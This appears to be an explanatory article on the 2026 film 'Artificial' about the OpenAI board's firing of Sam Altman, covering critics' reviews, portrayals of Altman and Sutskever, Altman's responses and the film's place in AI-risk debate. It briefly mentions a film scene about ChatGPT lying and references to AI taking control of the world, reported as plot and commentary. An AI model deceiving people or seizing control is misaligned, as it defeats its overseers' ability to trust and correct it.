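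The film also makes safety look more important as a motive than the evidence supports. It does raise the question of trust when Wales mentions accusations that Altman lied, manipulated people and stirred up divisions, which are close to those in Sutskever's memo. But the audience watches Sutskever grow afraid of AI over two decades of the story, and will naturally see the firing as a result of that fear. OpenAI's directors had a more ordinary problem, which was that they could not supervise a chief executive whose word they didn't trust. That is harder to dramatise through a scientist with a vision.

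The film's Sutskever cannot lie, which makes him the perfect opponent for a dishonest Altman, but the real Sutskever waited to act until the board's membership suited him. That isn't lying, and secrecy may have been the only practical way to remove so powerful an executive, but it suggests he was more calculating than the innocent whom reviewers describe.

The film may also change what Sutskever regrets. The *Oppenheimer* comparison suggests a scientist horrified by what he has created, but that week the real Sutskever expressed regret for his part in the firing.

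## How have critics and the AI world received it?

Critics at the autumn festivals mostly liked *Artificial*. On 6 October 2026, the day after the premiere, Rotten Tomatoes' *Artificial (2026)* showed a score of 92% from 12 reviews. Stern (2026), in *'Artificial' Reviews Are In*, reported the same score from 13 reviews a day later. Each score includes exactly one negative review. Rotten Tomatoes counts each review as either positive or negative, so the percentage measures how many critics recommended the film, not how much they liked it. The sample is so small that one more negative review would have lowered the later score to 86%.

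The individual grades are more modest. The *Financial Times* gave the film four stars out of five and *The Guardian* gave it three. Consequence and The A.V. Club each gave it a B. Some of the less enthusiastic reviews came out after those scores, including Olga Artemyeva's at ScreenAnarchy on 13 October.

Some of the warmest praise came from quick reactions to the premiere, which deserve less weight than full reviews. Stern quotes Clayton Davis of *Variety* calling the film Guadagnino's best in a decade, which, taken literally, would put it above *Call Me by Your Name*. Matt Neglia of the awards site Next Best Picture posted that it might be the most urgently relevant film of our time. Cheshire, who had a week to think about the film, was nearly as enthusiastic. He thought it was arguably Guadagnino's best work and far better than *After the Hunt*, which had opened the same festival a year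 earlier.

There are no box-office results yet, because the film doesn't open until 25 December. Its Oscar chances are also still speculation, since the Academy announces its nominations in January. In late November, Duffy (2026) called it an Oscar contender in *Film Review*, though one that leaves a sour taste. Cheshire expects Borisov's performance to win the most praise. He also explains why Neon might have wanted to start in New York. The festival there wasn't known for world premieres until 2025, when the distributor A24 unveiled *Marty Supreme*, which took nearly $200 million worldwide and earned a best picture nomination. This year the festival hosted seven world premieres.

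### Does the film condemn the AI industry?

Cheshire describes the film as a probing, often funny portrait of one part of Silicon Valley. He took from it that personality, ego and conflicting agendas are shaping how AI enters the world. The A.V. Club's reviewer found it much harsher. She thought Guadagnino and Rich were unkind to Altman, whom she describes as having bet everything on speed over safety, and that they side with sceptics such as Hinton.

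Both critics saw a damning portrait of Altman. Cheshire also calls the film's Altman duplicitous and a "quasi-sociopath", and came away asking whether anyone should want the planet's future in his hands. But the critics differ over how far the film's criticism extends to the rest of the industry, which matters for anyone hoping it will make a case for AI safety. A viewer could leave thinking that OpenAI needs a more honest chief executive without concluding that no private company should be racing to build AGI.

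Other critics saw a broader attack. Yorke (2026), in *'Artificial' Is a Horror Film of Our Horrific Times*, sees the film as showing the rot at the heart of the American dream. Adams opens his review with a fifty-foot bronze statue that had just gone up near Musk's rocket base in Texas. It depicts Prometheus, the Titan who stole fire for humanity. Joshua Rothkopf of the *Los Angeles Times* wrote that the film's vision was as scary as that of *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a 1970 film in which a defence computer takes control of the world.

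*Screen International* had almost the opposite complaint. Its critic, quoted by Stern, called the film "surprisingly toothless" and faulted the screenplay for giving no real insight into the people who make the technology. The critic may have been surprised partly because Amazon's exit led people to expect a film dangerous enough to frighten a studio. This criticism is compatible with The A.V. Club's description, since a film can be very rude about Altman and still explain little about why he and his colleagues acted as they did.

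Ryan (2026), in *In 'Artificial,' Luca Guadagnino Thinks We Are All Pretty Much Screwed*, gives the clearest account of how Guadagnino judges Altman in the film. Most critics compared it to *The Social Network*, David Fincher's film about the founding of Facebook. Ryan thinks Fincher came close to revering Mark Zuckerberg, portraying him as focused to a fault and driven by people who looked down on him. Garfield's Altman reminded Ryan more of *The Wolf of Wall Street*, Martin Scorsese's film about a hard-partying broker who cheats his clients. Garfield's Altman is a party boy too, but he is in charge of the future of humanity rather than just his clients' money.

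Ryan admits mixed feelings about Scorsese's film because critics argued over whether it made its crooks look cool. *Artificial* could prompt the same argument. Artemyeva, who didn't much like the film, found Garfield so charming that she thought viewers would want Altman to love them. His charm is a good way to show how Altman won people over, but it may also leave some viewers rather liking Altman.

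### Is Sutskever a person or an idea?

Artemyeva makes the most developed case against the film. She argues that the script turns Sutskever into a plot device. In her view, Borisov has only one trait to play in the role, an intense focus, first on the beauty of Sutskever's invention and later on the catastrophe it may cause. She sees the early Sutskever as a milder Sheldon Cooper, the socially inept physicist in the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*. In the second half, he loses even that characterization and merely represents idealism.

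She thinks this undermines the film's argument. If the danger of AI comes from the moral failures of the people who build it, an audience needs to see those people deal with one another believably, and she found very few scenes where they do. She also thinks Guadagnino and Rich make intelligent characters stupid so that nobody can miss the message, and make right and wrong much easier to tell apart than they are in life. She had the same objection to *After the Hunt*, in which everyone rushes to support a woman who alleges sexual assault.

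She thinks *Artificial* has the ambition of *The Social Network*, which Sorkin wrote, but ends up closer to his new film, *The Social Reckoning*, which reached cinemas around the time of the New York premiere. In her view, both films come from justified anger at careless corporations, and both rely on ideas in place of developed characters. She says that after watching *The Social Reckoning*, the only thing she knew for certain about its heroine was that she couldn't eat gluten.

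Several critics disagree with her about Sutskever. Cheshire calls Borisov's performance the most focused and realistic in the film. The A.V. Club says he keeps a kind of innocence throughout, which gives the part more depth than his stoic face first suggests, and that a restless impatience explains his poor manners and lack of business sense. Gohil finds the film compelling more for its human ambition, fear and desire for control than for the technology. Nicolas Rapold of the *Financial Times*, quoted on Rotten Tomatoes, also credits the strange power of the two lead performances.

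Part of this disagreement is about acting, which no outside evidence can settle, but Artemyeva is probably right about the script. The film's Sutskever, who cannot lie, is simpler than the real man, who waited for a friendlier board before moving against Altman. Borisov can make the character vivid without making him more complicated. Her complaint also applies to thinly drawn smaller roles such as Murati and Brockman, but it applies least to Altman. She concedes that Garfield makes Altman a convincing, flawed human being, though she credits the actor and the real Altman, not Rich.

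It is less clear whether the film talks down to its audience. Cheshire worried about nearly the opposite, that Rich's fast dialogue might overwhelm viewers with jargon, although he thought it helped immerse them and that newcomers would follow the story perfectly well. Both critics can be right, because characters can use difficult technical language while facing a very simple moral choice. Consequence, which gave the film a respectable grade, also thought it lacked subtlety and was no better than earlier true stories about Silicon Valley.

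### Is it too funny, or not funny enough?

Critics who disagree about nearly everything else in the film have doubts about Barinholtz's Musk. Cheshire, who admires the film, calls the performance cartoonish and so broad that it almost doesn't work. He places it at the opposite extreme from Borisov's realism, with Garfield in between, borrowing from both. Artemyeva thinks the writing loses any pretence of nuance with Musk and becomes a sketch from *Saturday Night Live*, the television comedy show where Rich used to work.

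The real Musk had been warning about AI for years before ChatGPT. If the exaggerated portrayal makes audiences laugh whenever he speaks, they are less likely to notice when he has a point about safety or Altman. But Musk's public behaviour is often so strange that a restrained performance might have seemed less accurate.

Critics disagreed about whether the comedy and the dread belong in the same film. *The Guardian* called the result muddled and a "tonal jumble", though it found parts of it chilling. Zacharek (2026), in *'Artificial' Is a Hugely Entertaining Movie About Despair for the Future*, thought the two belonged together and found the film both despairing and exhilarating. The A.V. Club likened Damon Albarn's score to a funeral dirge, which hangs over the jokes as if all the characters were sitting on a bomb. Guadagnino may have intended the combination to be unsettling, since the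 characters are having a wonderful time while building something that some of them think could kill everyone.

Guadagnino's direction divides critics in much the same way. He fills the film's two hours and twenty minutes with sharp cuts and people moving at different speeds. The Californian sun keeps shining into characters' eyes, mostly Altman's, which The A.V. Club reads as an attempt to throw light on backroom deals and manipulation. Artemyeva thinks the style overwhelms the story instead of supporting it, and says Guadagnino made the same mistake in *After the Hunt*.

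### What did Altman say about it?

Altman has judged only the trailer. *Sam Altman Reacts to Andrew Garfield's 'Artificial' Imitation* (Stern, 2026), published on the day of the premiere, reports his comments from a *Vanity Fair* interview. He said the filmmakers were trying to make a good movie, and perhaps it would be good, but he didn't think they were trying for accuracy and expected the film to get only his walk right.

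Altman said he knew about the walk because he had seen it. He had ignored notices about filming on his street, then went out for coffee one morning and found cameras and Garfield, dressed like him and carrying the same type of backpack. It felt to him like a glitch in a simulation. They waved at each other and have never spoken. AsiaOne's *Sam Altman found it 'really weird' seeing Andrew Garfield portray him* (2026) made this anecdote its headline.

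Garfield disputes Altman's story about meeting him on set, according to Welch (2026), in *Andrew Garfield Disputes Sam Altman's Story About Meeting on 'Artificial' Set*. A wave across a street is a poor basis for judging Altman's character, even though the film is about whether he tells the truth. Altman may have seen a stand-in, or Garfield may not have noticed or remembered him.

Altman's main factual objection was to the scene in which his character enters a bunker with guns on the walls. He said no such bunker exists, though he admitted that he has a survivalist mindset and owns a ranch that can run off the grid. He is probably right about the bunker, but that detail is minor compared with the film's main charge that he manipulated the people who worked with him.

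Altman also denied any part in Amazon's decision to drop the film. He said he had not spoken to Amazon about it, had never discussed it with Bezos, and knew of nobody else who had approached Amazon. His denial is consistent with the public evidence but proves little by itself, since he would have a motive to deny pressure on Amazon if there had been any.

Sam Altman's younger brother Jack, a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, had responded a month earlier, on the day the first trailer came out. He posted that he would love nothing more than a feature-length film making fun of his brother, but Ray (2026) reports in *Sam Altman's Brother Shares Blunt Reaction to Andrew Garfield in 'Artificial' Trailer* that this one didn't impress him.

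In a Semafor column written a month before the premiere, the technology journalist Reed Albergotti compared the trailer to a Bond film and thought the real story of the startup was more interesting. The A.V. Club, which had seen the whole film, also called Garfield's Altman a manipulative Bond villain, but enjoyed the character.

Albergotti also noted that the trailer appeared on 8 September, the same day OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. No AI company had managed that before. The problem concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. He saw the two events as typical of OpenAI, which keeps reaching impressive milestones while fighting terrible publicity. A film that treats the company mainly as a story of ego and deceit leaves out much of why people who work in AI find it exciting. It may also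 leave out much of why some of them are frightened, because a system that can solve such problems is harder to dismiss as hype.

### Has it changed the public debate?

Critics call the film urgent partly because of what was happening the autumn they saw it. About a month before the premiere, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from its rival Anthropic and issued a public warning. Cheshire quotes Coxon as saying that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon added that no other human activity is as dangerous, and that many executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible in the press but admit in private that they are afraid.

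Coxon's statement is good evidence of what some people inside these companies say to one another, but weaker evidence that they are right, partly because people who expect AI to become extremely powerful are more likely to work on it. The gap Coxon describes between private fear and public calm is close to the one in the film's scene about ChatGPT's lie, so an audience that had just read the warning would find that scene much easier to believe.

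According to Cheshire, Coxon's warning caused worldwide discussion about the dangers of AI and the need to contain it, and he thinks this could make *Artificial* the most important dramatic film of 2026. People were already arguing about whether AI could kill them when the film arrived.

Artemyeva is more suspicious of the timing. She predicted that the film would win almost universal praise simply because nearly everyone now agrees that its target could easily destroy humanity. Some reviews support her prediction, since Neglia praised the film's relevance and Rapold called it a necessary reminder. But *The Guardian* and *Screen International* gave it mixed reviews, and many of the favourable reviews spend more time on the acting than on the state of the world.

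TheWrap's critic hoped the film could be more than a reminder of what people might lose. Neither this hope nor Cheshire's prediction of the film's influence is evidence that anyone has changed their mind. The first trailer went viral, according to Ray, which shows that people were curious. Garfield stopped using ChatGPT after the shoot, but he had spent months playing Altman, so his reaction isn't much of a guide to what a cinema audience will do.

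Better evidence of the film's influence would be a survey of people before and after they saw it, or a politician who cited it as a reason for supporting a law. A general rise in public worry this winter would be much weaker evidence, because Coxon's warning or whatever the AI companies do next could also have caused it.
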